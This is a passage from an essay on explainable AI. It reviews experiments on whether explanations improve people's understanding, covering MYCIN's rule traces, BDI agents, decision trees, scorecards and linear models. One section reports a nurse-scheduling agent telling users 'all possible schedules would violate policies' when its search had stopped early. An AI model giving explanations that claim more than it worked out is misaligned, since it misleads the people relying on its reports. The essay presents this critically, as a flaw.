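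The explanations may have changed how people sorted. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and had explanations, the number who used something like quicksort, another efficient method, rose from 7 in practice to 13 in the test. The group's quicksort-like answers scored 0.83 on average, and its other answers 0.73. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison, because the researchers looked at several sorting methods in each group and reported the most striking changes. If the change is real, average accuracy would not have shown it.

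### Explanations that seem good

Experts had to write the explanations in the game and sorting studies by hand, using templates for each task. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) instead had language models write explanations that taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. A good test splits the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven provides only 0.54 bits. Participants scored more points for more informative tests.

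A machine-learning program learned this strategy as a set of rules. Language models translated the rules into plain-English explanations, and three language models scored the explanations. The researchers then chose from the top quarter after checking for mistakes. Some of the high-scoring explanations were wrong because they ignored the structure of the circuit.

The analysis included 144 people. Forty learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations by experts. All then took a test on circuits and on two disguised versions of the same problem: finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on any of the three problems (*p* = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

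Yet the language-model judges had rated the new explanations above the experts' templates from the earlier studies. They gave higher scores for depth and detail, and could not detect when an explanation was harder to understand than the task was to solve. The explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from early 2025. Later models might well write better ones, but finding out would still take an experiment with people.

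Among the 56 people who did well on their first test item, those given expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than both other groups. Ai and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. If the result holds up, it would only partly support the understanding condition, because the people who benefited were already doing well.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil (2002), cited in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024), tested how well people understood everyday objects by having them explain the objects in diagrams. They found that people systematically overestimated their understanding, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

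If a bank asked its customers whether a refusal letter was clear, they could therefore give it excellent ratings even if they had learned nothing from it. Such a letter could even do harm, since an applicant who wrongly believes she knows why the bank refused her has less reason to ask. Satisfaction isn't good evidence that the understanding condition holds, though it may be worth measuring for other purposes.

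### What someone who understands can do

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but they broadly agree that it comes in degrees and requires more than a feeling of insight. On one influential kind of account, a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation of its causes and can use that explanation. For example, someone who was refused a loan could use it to work out whether a smaller loan would be approved.

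An explanation can meet the understanding condition without being complete. A lay person who learns about drought and rising temperatures gains some real understanding of why wildfires have become more frequent, even though a climate scientist understands it better.

Speith and colleagues argue that research on explainable AI should describe understanding as a set of abilities, because experimenters can test abilities. They distinguish six groups of them. For a loan agent, these might be:

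- **Recognising:** knowing what the output stands for, for example that "0.27" is a score and that anything above zero means approval.
- **Assessing:** noticing that a decision is unreasonable or rests on a mistake.
- **Predicting:** saying what the agent will decide about a new application.
- **Intervening:** working out what to change to get a different decision.
- **Explaining:** describing how the agent got from the application to the decision.
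- **Designing:** specifying the parts of such an agent and how they fit together.

The abilities are listed roughly from easiest to hardest, with intervening and explaining about equally hard. A person can have one of the harder abilities without having all of the easier ones. Researchers have tested several of these abilities in people reading decision trees and other simple models.

The accuracy scores in the experiments by Muggleton, Ai and their colleagues mostly measure whether people can predict or apply what a program has learned. The answers are easy to score because they are either right or wrong, but people can score well without understanding the program's reasoning. For example, a mortgage broker who has seen hundreds of a bank's decisions may predict new ones very well without knowing any of the steps behind them.

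A test of performance may not show whether people can explain what they do. In the Island Game study, Ai and colleagues asked some of the crowdworkers to describe their strategies. People who had seen explanations gave 37 descriptions of win-in-two moves, of which only two were of high quality, compared with one of 33 from people who hadn't seen any. Yet the explanations had improved play on exactly these positions.

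Which ability matters depends on what the explanation is for. If it is meant to let people contest decisions, assessing and intervening seem more important than predicting what will happen to strangers. A bank could test assessing by showing people a file that records two missed payments, along with bank statements that show only one, and seeing whether they find the mistake and realise that it changed the decision. It could test intervening by asking them for the largest loan that the agent would approve. Neither test requires people to describe the whole agent.

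### The group, the baseline and the task

As with the surgeons and their patients, the choice of participants can determine the result, and an average over two very different groups would not describe either accurately. Even the experiments on people with no special training are limited in this respect. The Island Game analysis included only the 58 of 90 crowdworkers with middling scores, because people who were already excellent or who struggled with the interface could have distorted the results. The sorting analysis included 79 of 124 participants, based on a reasoning test. These exclusions make an effect easier to detect, but the results may not apply to all of a bank's customers, who include people at both ends of the range.

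The test can also misclassify an agent that people already predict well without an explanation. After thirty examples, people might predict the decisions of a very simple loan agent with 95% accuracy. An explanation could then add at most five points, and a small study would probably find no significant effect. Taken literally, the understanding condition would then classify the agent as opaque, even though it is easy to understand. A tester can avoid this by comparing the explanation with no information at all, or by testing an ability that examples don't teach, such as finding a mistake in a file.

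The choice of test cases matters because a false explanation can also raise people's scores. Suppose an agent decides by postcode, but the bank says it decides by income. If people with high incomes mostly live in the postcodes the agent favours, readers of the false explanation will predict most decisions correctly, and the explanatory effect will be positive. To expose the problem, the tester has to include well-paid applicants from the other postcodes. Random cases may contain too few of them to make a difference, so the tester also needs evidence from the agent itself that the explanation is faithful.

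## Rule-based agents

A rule-based agent can record which rules it applied and to which facts. These are the same rules the program ran, so nobody has to guess how it reached its conclusion. The programmer also wrote the rules in terms that refer to things in the world, such as income or fever. For these reasons, people treat rule-based agents as the standard case of transparency.

### How a rule engine works

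A rule engine is the program that applies the rules. It starts with a set of facts and a set of rules, and repeats three operations:

1. Compare the conditions of every rule with the facts, and put each rule whose conditions hold on a list called the agenda.
2. Take the top rule off the agenda and carry out its action, which is called firing the rule. The action often adds a new fact.
3. Update the agenda, because the new fact may satisfy the conditions of other rules or stop some from applying.

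The engine stops when the agenda is empty. Given the loan rules, for example, it first adds the facts "reliable" and "affordable", which satisfy the conditions of the approval rule. If the engine also records each firing, with the facts that triggered it and the fact it added, it produces a trace that meets the step condition as easily as the loan rules do.

An engine can also work backwards from a question to the rules that might answer it. MYCIN is the best-known program to explain itself this way.

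### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. Its rules came from medical experts. Under one rule, if an organism is round and Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. The rule gives this conclusion a certainty factor of 0.8, where 1 means definite.

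To identify an organism, MYCIN collected all the rules that could draw a conclusion about its identity. If it could not yet settle a condition in one of those rules, that condition became a new goal, and MYCIN looked for rules that could settle it. If there were none, it asked the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN stored these steps in a "history tree", which recorded every goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and why any of them failed.

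A doctor could move around the tree with two commands, one of which was WHY. In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that normally live in the body. Typing WHY again moves one level up the tree and shows that the category is needed to identify the organism.

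The HOW command moves down the tree. When the doctor asks how MYCIN reached its conclusion about the oxygen, it cites Rule 27. When she asks about the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question she answered.

MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and reported the condition that failed. The rule required a round organism, but this one was rod-shaped.

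These explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the work by the MYCIN team, recounts that the first version printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that an English translation would be useful to doctors. When they later surveyed 200 physicians, they found that good explanations were the most important requirement for such a program.

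MYCIN's explanations were faithful to its rules because it translated the rules it had used. It could not translate its engine in this way, so the programmers wrote their knowledge of how the engine chose and tried rules into the explanation code by hand. If someone had changed the engine without updating that code, MYCIN could have given false explanations of why it tried one rule and not another.

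### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

MYCIN gave advice on one case at a time, whereas a household robot may act for hours and have to change its plans. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, argue that an agent of this kind needs four abilities. It must be able to

- explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered,
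- report what it did, in as much or as little detail as the listener wants,
- explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and
- put all of this in terms of concepts that people know, such as goals and beliefs.

They knew of no system that could do all four. Such a system would need to represent its choices in a form that supports explanation, record the options it rejected and why, and retrieve the relevant parts when asked a question. They also suggested testing whether people can predict the agent's behaviour after an explanation, which is close to measuring the explanatory effect.

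Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a common design, already use the concepts that Langley and colleagues ask for. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). These terms name data structures in the program and don't imply that the agent wants anything.

The programmer gives the agent a library of plans, each much like a rule of the form "if this happens and these things are true, then do this". In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) write each plan as *π* = (*τ*, *γ*, *β*), where *τ* is the event that triggers the plan, *γ* is a condition on the context, and *β* is the body, a sequence of actions and smaller plans. When an event matches *τ*, the agent checks whether *γ* follows from its beliefs *B* (written *B* ⊨ *γ*). If it does, the agent can adopt the plan as an intention.

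Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot asked to put dirty cups in the dishwasher. It is standing closer to the cups, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it. This looks like a mistake until the robot explains that it can't open the dishwasher while holding anything.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes how to read such an explanation off the agent's plans. The plans form a tree with the main goal at the top, alternative ways of achieving it below, and individual actions at the bottom. An agent that wants coffee can get it from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, from the office of a colleague called Ann, if she is in, or from a shop, which costs money. Suppose the agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you fetch your own card?" contains six factors:

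- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The algorithm finds the goal by looking further up the tree from the action. The beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible or ruled out an alternative. The preferences come from choices where the agent passed over another available option. In this basic version, a listener who hears "It preferred kitchen coffee" learns little more than that the agent chose kitchen coffee. Programmers can make the answer more useful by adding information about what makes one option better.

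### "Why this and not that?"

Someone who asks about the card may only want to know why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's. Winikoff's algorithm can answer this contrastive question by leaving out the factors that both options share. Only two of the six remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use that one.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length as the full one grew. This is encouraging for large agents, whose full explanations are the hardest to understand.

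Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online, and analysed 104 of the 161 responses after removing careless and inconsistent ones. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and a third got none.

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. For the robot, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (*p* = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (*p* = 0.04). People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others. They rated their own understanding significantly higher with contrastive explanations in only one of the six scenarios (*p* = 0.04). The chance of at least one such result would be about one in four even if the explanations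 made no difference, assuming the scenarios were independent.

Neither type of explanation led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations can reduce confidence.

The study gives developers a reason not to assume that an explanation helps just because it is correct. But it doesn't show that the agents fail the understanding condition, because participants didn't have to predict what the robot would do next, and trust is different from understanding. Someone who learns how a drone makes decisions might trust it less for good reason.

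### Explanations from broken policies

Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, describe an agent that schedules nurses according to 20 written policies. The agent adds a penalty whenever a schedule breaks a policy. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, while ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3. The agent looks for the schedule with the lowest total penalty.

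When someone asks about a decision, the program forces the opposite decision, runs the scheduler again and reports which policies the new schedule breaks. For example, if someone asks why Zelda has Saturday 3 February off, the program reports that a schedule without that day off would break the policy that her first weekly day off should be a Saturday.

In a harder case, someone asks why Howard, who has no listed preferences, isn't on the day shift on 8 February. With Howard forced onto that shift, the program searches for five seconds, then stops and uses the latest schedule it has found, in which a nurse called Yanni loses her preferred day shift. It reports that if Howard worked that day, "all possible schedules would violate policies". The search had not established this, because it stopped before trying every possibility. The program adds a note that other schedules might break different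 policies, but not that one might break none. So even an agent made of readable rules can give an explanation that goes beyond what it worked out.

Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine said that Zelda's made sense straight away, and nine said the same of Howard's. Three wanted more information about Zelda and five about Howard. The study was small and measured only whether people felt they understood.

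### Rules without their reasons

The best-known objection to treating a trace as an explanation came from William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations. He tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that the rules left out much of what a student needed. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a book chapter edited from his 1983 article, discusses this rule: if the patient is under eight, don't prescribe tetracycline.

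Anyone can follow that rule, but it leaves out the reason for it, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he knew what all the words meant but didn't understand why the rule was correct.

Someone who knows a rule but not the reason for it can't tell when to make an exception. A doctor who knows that young children aren't given tetracycline because it can stain their teeth can decide to give it to a child who might otherwise die of an infection it would cure. Similarly, a loan applicant who reads that her debt payments must stay under 40% of her income doesn't learn why the limit is 40% or whether it makes sense for her.

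MYCIN could still count as transparent despite Clancey's objection, because its reasoning included nothing about teeth and a faithful account of its steps would not mention them. The people who wrote the rule had that reason in mind, though Clancey found that doctors often struggled to give reasons for rules they followed. Someone who reads the tetracycline rule can predict what MYCIN will do with a seven-year-old, and so understands the agent better than before, but she cannot assess whether MYCIN is right. Clancey's objection is therefore strongest if the purpose of an explanation is to let people challenge a decision.

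Some of what Clancey found missing did affect the program's behaviour, though. One rule linking alcoholism to certain causes of meningitis applies only if the patient is over 17. This condition prevents MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, but a reader could easily take it for medical evidence about adults because it looks exactly like the other conditions.

Clancey explains that the certainty factors in many rules combine how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider it when choosing a treatment. A reader who sees 0.4 next to a dangerous organism can't tell how much of that number reflects how likely the organism is.

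### Order, size and unfamiliar terms

MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers depended on when someone had entered each rule. If a doctor wanted to know why it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the faithful answer could be that alcoholism was in Rule 535 and steroids were in Rule 543, which isn't a medical reason.

In other systems, the order in which rules fire can change the decision. The *CLIPS User's Guide*, which covers a language for writing rule-based programs, lists seven ways of choosing among rules that are ready to fire, one of them random. By default, among rules of equal priority, the one that became ready most recently fires first.

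Suppose a bank's program has one rule for refusing anyone with two missed payments and another for approving anyone who has been a customer for ten years. The program sends out the first decision it reaches. It could approve or refuse an applicant who meets both conditions, depending on which fact it loaded last, so she could not predict the result from the rules alone.

A rule-based agent's reasoning is harder to follow when it has many rules. When a user asked MYCIN how it had used the fact about oxygen, it listed three rules that had used the fact, five that had failed because of it and nine more that would have used it but had failed for other reasons. It gave only the rules' numbers, and the user had to ask to see the rules themselves. To understand them, a patient would also have to know what words like "gramneg" and "facultative" meant.

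### Adding reasons and leaving out steps

Clancey responded by adding the missing knowledge. He separated it into three kinds: the support for a rule, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth; the structure of the subject, such as which diseases are types of infection; and the strategy for choosing what to consider next. A new program, NEOMYCIN, had explicit general rules for its strategy, such as one for considering the common causes of a disease before the unusual ones.

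He also describes a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by connecting them to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The explanation for the alcoholism rule is that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

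An explanation of a rule has no natural stopping point. For the tetracycline rule, it could continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey suggests stopping at something the listener already understands, and most people already understand why black teeth are undesirable. Adding reasons also takes a lot of time. Reorganising MYCIN's rules for NEOMYCIN took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them.

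Added reasons can be false, too. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Researchers have discredited that explanation, although it still works as a memory aid. A tester can't confirm an added reason from the trace and would need to check it separately.

Another reply is to summarise the log. *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023) turns the same log into accounts for different readers. Developers get every event, including the start of each reasoning cycle. Designers get a shorter first-person story about what the agent believed, wanted and did. Users are meant to get an account in the terms of their own field. A summary is easier to read than the full log, but it is faithful only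 if it keeps the events that decided the outcome.

How much an explanation should leave out depends on the listener. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that MYCIN's rules often omitted causes that experts already knew but novices needed, and that its explanations did not vary with the user. Wallis built a prototype that rated the complexity of each rule and concept and chose which steps to explain according to the user's expertise.

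The remaining reply is to give only the steps that bear on the question. Wang and colleagues asked 33 students, researchers and academics to rate explanations of surprising things a kitchen robot did:

| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The facts that mattered for this action | 4.38 |
| Those facts and a further, redundant action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
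| An extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only the overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action | 1.53 |

People clearly disliked explanations that left out relevant facts. They minded extra material much less, which suggests that leaving out too much is the more serious mistake, at least for a simple robot. They didn't always want an explanation, but each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale roughly tripled the odds that they did.

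Contrastive explanations also select steps, but they have to address the alternative the listener has in mind. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know, and they preferred the full explanation. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari propose a method for BDI agents that addresses this problem by letting users name the alternative.

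### Which rule-based agents pass

A small set of rules in everyday words probably meets both conditions if the order of the rules is fixed and stated, or makes no difference. The loan rules are an example. A simple household robot with BDI plans is also a good candidate, because its steps are things like "The dishwasher is closed" and "My hands are full". But studies of such robots have mostly measured ratings and trust, so there is still little evidence that explanations improve people's understanding of them.

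MYCIN's reasoning divides into steps, provided that the steps include the order in which it tried its rules. Whether a lay person could understand those steps depends on the person. Doctors knew the vocabulary and could supply many of the missing reasons themselves. Most patients could do neither, so MYCIN was probably opaque to them. Clancey had come to a similar view by 1993, when he wrote that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on how its design relates to the practices of the people who use it, not on the system alone.

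A program with thousands of rules, or one whose result depends on the order in which facts arrive, will probably meet only the step condition. Selecting the relevant steps could change that for questions about a single decision, but it would help less with predicting new decisions, which may depend on rules the listener has never seen.

The nurse scheduler may not even pass the step condition. Its policies are easy to read, and anyone can check whether a finished schedule follows them, but they only describe what a good schedule looks like. The agent finds one by searching a huge number of combinations, and the policies don't show why it chose that schedule over another that would have scored just as well.

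## Statistical models whose calculations can be followed

Some statistical models are small enough to work through on paper, although people who sort agents by technique classify statistical ones as opaque. Decision trees, scorecards, linear models and small Bayesian networks can all decide on a loan using calculations that a person can follow.

### A tree grown from old loans

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. A learning program can build one from records. Suppose a bank has records of 100 past loans, and 20 of the borrowers failed to repay. The program tries many possible questions and keeps the one that best separates these 20 from the rest. That question might be whether debt payments take up at least 40% of the borrower's income. Of the 30 borrowers at or above 40%, 15 failed to repay, compared with 5 of the 70 below it.

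The program then repeats the search within each group. It might divide the 70 into 10 people who had defaulted before, 3 of whom failed to repay, and 60 who hadn't, 2 of whom failed to repay. The groups at the ends of the branches are called leaves. The bank could refuse anyone who falls in a leaf where more than a quarter of the loans failed.

The applicant who earns 36,000, pays 12,000 on her debts and has never defaulted ends up in the group of 60, and the bank approves her loan. Each step is a comparison whose result selects a branch. Her path can also be written as an if-then rule: if debt payments are under 40% of income and there is no past default, then approve the loan.

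So a learned tree is built by statistical methods but works like a set of rules. A banker could have written the same tree from experience, and both versions would produce identical traces. Both should be classified the same way, because the two-part test is about how an agent reasons, not who or what designed it.

The rule's origin does matter if she asks why the limit is 40%. A banker might have a reason, even if the rule leaves it out, as Clancey found with MYCIN. For the learned tree, the only reason may be that 40% best separated the borrowers in the records.

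### Dividing systems by form

Wahde and Virgolin (2022), in *Conversational Agents*, object to a similar confusion between how a system was built and what form it takes. Many authors divide programs that converse with people into rule-based systems and systems based on AI, by which they mean deep neural networks. Wahde and Virgolin argue against this division for three reasons: rule-based systems are also part of AI, machine-learning methods can help to build them, and the word "rule" is general enough to apply to the individual components of a neural network.

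One proposed alternative is to divide systems into interpretable ones and black boxes. An interpretable system consists of parts that people can understand, such as if-then-else rules or sorting functions, and each part carries out a high-level operation directly. In a black box, the same operation depends on a huge number of parameters acting together. Its proponents stress that an interpretable system's behavior can in principle be just as sophisticated as a black box's.

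This division rightly puts the learned tree next to the handwritten one. It comes close to testing whether the reasoning divides into steps, but it doesn't settle whether a lay person can understand that reasoning. Even a tree with 10,000 branching points would consist entirely of understandable parts. Wahde and Virgolin also want a human operator to be able to understand how a system handles, for example, a credit decision, but an operator may know far more than the applicant.

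Models that add up numbers are a harder case, because each number may be easy to understand but the decision comes from all of them together.

### Adding up points

A scoring system assigns points for facts about a person, adds them up and compares the total with a cutoff. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) counts scoring systems among the easiest models to understand, and mentions their use in credit scoring and in estimating the risk of death in intensive care.

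Here is an invented scorecard for the loan agent, which approves anyone with at least 60 points:

| Fact | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | Under 20,000 | 0 |
| | 20,000 to 39,999 | 15 |
| | 40,000 or more | 25 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Under 20% | 30 |
| | 20% to just under 40% | 20 |
| | 40% or more | 5 |
| Past defaults | None | 30 |
| | One or more | 0 |

The applicant gets 15 points for her income, 20 for her debt payments and 30 for having no defaults. Her total is 65, so the agent approves the loan. If her debt payments rose to 15,000, they would be 42% of her income, her total would fall to 50 and the agent would refuse. It would also refuse if her file wrongly recorded a default, since she would then have only 35 points. She could spot that mistake from the card and work out that correcting it would restore the 30 points.

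Each award of points is a step, and so are the addition and the final comparison. Unlike a refusal under the loan rules, a refusal by scorecard needn't come from any one line. The three loan rules would refuse someone who earns 60,000 and pays 30,000 on debts, but the scorecard gives him 25 + 5 + 30 = 60 points and a loan, because his income makes up for his debts. If the bank tells a refused applicant only that her debts were too high, it leaves out that a higher income would also have been enough.

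### Weights instead of points

A linear model uses weights where a scorecard uses points, and each step is one fact's contribution to the total. The small loan network makes the same decisions as a linear model with a weight of 3.5 on income (in units of 100,000) and −3 on the debt share. The applicant's income contributes 3.5 × 0.36 = 1.26 and her debt share contributes −3 × 0.33 = −0.99. The total is 0.27, which is above zero, so she gets the loan.

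Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in one input will change the output. They argue that linear models are especially easy to question in this way. For example, a linear model might judge whether a text is positive by adding up weights for thousands of words. Nobody could do that sum in their head, but a reader who has the total can work out the effect of removing one word by subtracting its weight.

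Generalized additive models extend this idea by replacing each weight with a curve. The effect of age on a patient's risk can then be flat until middle age and steep afterwards. The model still adds up the contributions, so people can look at one curve at a time.

### A small Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts directly affect the probabilities of others. Suppose a bank believes that unstable work makes people more likely to miss payments and to fail to repay a new loan. The bank can't tell from the application form whether someone's work is unstable, but it can see missed payments.

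The bank's records cover 1,000 past borrowers. Of the 100 with unstable work, 60 had missed a payment on another debt, as had 90 of the remaining 900. About 30% of borrowers with unstable work failed to repay, compared with 10% of the others. For a new applicant who has missed a payment, the agent takes two steps:

1. It estimates how likely unstable work is. In the records, 150 people had missed a payment, and 60 of them had unstable work, so the probability is 60/150 = 40%. In symbols, *P*(*U* | *M*) = *P*(*M* | *U*) × *P*(*U*) / *P*(*M*) = 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.15 = 0.4, where *U* is unstable work and *M* is a missed payment.
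2. It uses this to estimate the risk of not repaying: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%.

If the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 15%, it refuses this applicant, whose estimated risk was 12% before the bank knew about the missed payment. The second step depends on the assumption that missed payments are informative about repayment only because of what they suggest about work. The network's diagram shows this assumption by having no arrow directly from missed payments to repayment.

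All four models meet the step condition when they are small, because their results mean something in the task, changing a result can change the decision, and someone can state each procedure. This does not establish whether lay people can use them.

### Tables, trees, rules and weights

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of presenting a model. Business students who had never used any of the three had to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured their accuracy, speed and confidence.

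Decision tables performed best. A decision table lists combinations of conditions and the decision for each. In these tables, exactly one entry applied to any case. The students were probably close to lay people with these formats, although business students may be more used to tables than most people.

Other formats did better in other experiments. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes one in which trees worked better than a hierarchical table for following investment strategies. In another, structured text worked better than both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions that led to a given action.

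A much larger recent experiment suggests that no format is best in general. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) collected 27,600 answers from 340 people who were given linear weights, a decision tree or both. The participants predicted how an AI system would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes, and tried to change the classification by changing one attribute.

Weights helped people most with the wines, and decision trees helped most with the mushrooms, whose attributes had less linear effects. People were worse at changing a classification than at predicting one. They also used the decision tree less accurately from memory than when they could see it, but this was not true of the weights. If the same holds for loan decisions, a bank that uses a decision tree should let applicants keep a copy.

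The experiment is weaker evidence about agents that are themselves trees or linear models, because its AI system was a small neural network that the weights and trees only imitated. Weights may have helped more with the wines partly because they imitated the network better, rather than because people found them easier to read.

### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the complexity of a single format, the decision set, which is a collection of if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble ones a program might learn from data. The rules were for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

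There were six experiments with 150 online participants each. People had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether it would still be right if one of the observations changed. Three kinds of complexity had different effects on how long correct answers took:

- Adding newly defined concepts increased the time by up to about 20 seconds.
- Making the rules longer or more numerous added up to about 10 seconds.
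- Repeating the same conditions in more rules had no significant effect.

People were also faster when a complicated condition stayed inside a long rule than when it had its own name and definition. That fits the finding by Muggleton and colleagues that an extra named step doesn't generally make a program easier to understand. Splitting an agent's reasoning into more steps may better meet the requirement that it divide into steps, but still make it more work for a lay person to follow.

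None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy before speed, so people responded to difficulty by taking longer. But they analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mostly because the others had failed practice questions. Many of those excluded may have been rushing to get paid, but some may not have understood the rules, and the results are weak evidence about people like them.

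The difficulty of following a decision tree seems to depend more on the number of comparisons a reader has to follow than on the size of the tree. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) put 98 questions to 69 people, including novices and experts in data mining. They varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each point and the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question. That depth had the greatest influence on difficulty. The same tree could therefore be easy for one applicant to follow and hard for another whose path through it is longer.

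### Clear models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the most informative study of linear models. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. In the first two, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some people saw the weights, such as $350,000 added to the predicted price for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Every version predicted the same prices for the apartments in the main comparison, so only the presentation differed.

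Everyone first saw ten apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices. They then guessed what the model would predict for new apartments, which is nearly the comparison that the explanatory effect requires. People who saw the two weights did significantly better than the other groups (*p* < 0.001). Those who saw all eight weights did worst, worse even than people who saw no weights. The researchers noticed this last result only after the experiment, but it occurred again in the second experiment.

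By this measure, a linear model with two features meets the understanding condition, and one with eight may fail it even though each feature's contribution is easy to calculate. But the eight-feature model had an odd negative weight on the total number of rooms, which may have confused people, so the result doesn't establish a general limit between two and eight features.

Seeing the weights did not help people catch mistakes. One apartment in the study had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price for it was far too high because the bathrooms alone added over a million dollars. People who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who didn't (*p* = 0.003 in the first experiment).

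Information overload probably caused this. In the third experiment, people gave their own estimates before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms also removed any significant difference. A clerk who checks many loan files could make the same kind of mistake, but an applicant looking at her own file is in a better position because she knows the facts.

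*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use a model more when it is transparent. In the study, 280 people were asked to predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of an additive model, and about half saw its curves for temperature, time of day and four other features. Seeing the curves did not make people significantly more likely to choose the model, although their errors were slightly lower. Letting people adjust the model's predictions made them more likely to choose it.

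Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues likewise found that people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box. Like the trust ratings in Winikoff's study, these results are not evidence against the understanding condition. But the bicycle study did not test whether people could anticipate the model or catch unusual mistakes, so it neither confirms nor overturns the more troubling findings about apartments.

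### Where people lose track

A model can become too large to follow without changing its form. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, began with an equation that predicted loan defaults from 42 features. It multiplied the features together after raising each to a power, which becomes a linear model if you take logarithms. They then simplified it and measured the loss on a scale where a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.10:

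| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| All 42 features | 0.886 |
| The most important features only (seven in the published example) | 0.885 |
| The same features, with only the direction of each effect | 0.642 |
| A scorecard with one yes-or-no condition per feature | 0.329 |
| A count of how many conditions hold | 0.300 |

Removing features barely worsened the predictions, so a model with dozens of features may be far larger than it needs to be. Predictions got much worse when amounts were turned into yes-or-no conditions, but these conditions only split each feature at its median. A scorecard designed from the start, with several bands per feature, could do much better, so the result doesn't show that scorecards are bad at predicting defaults.

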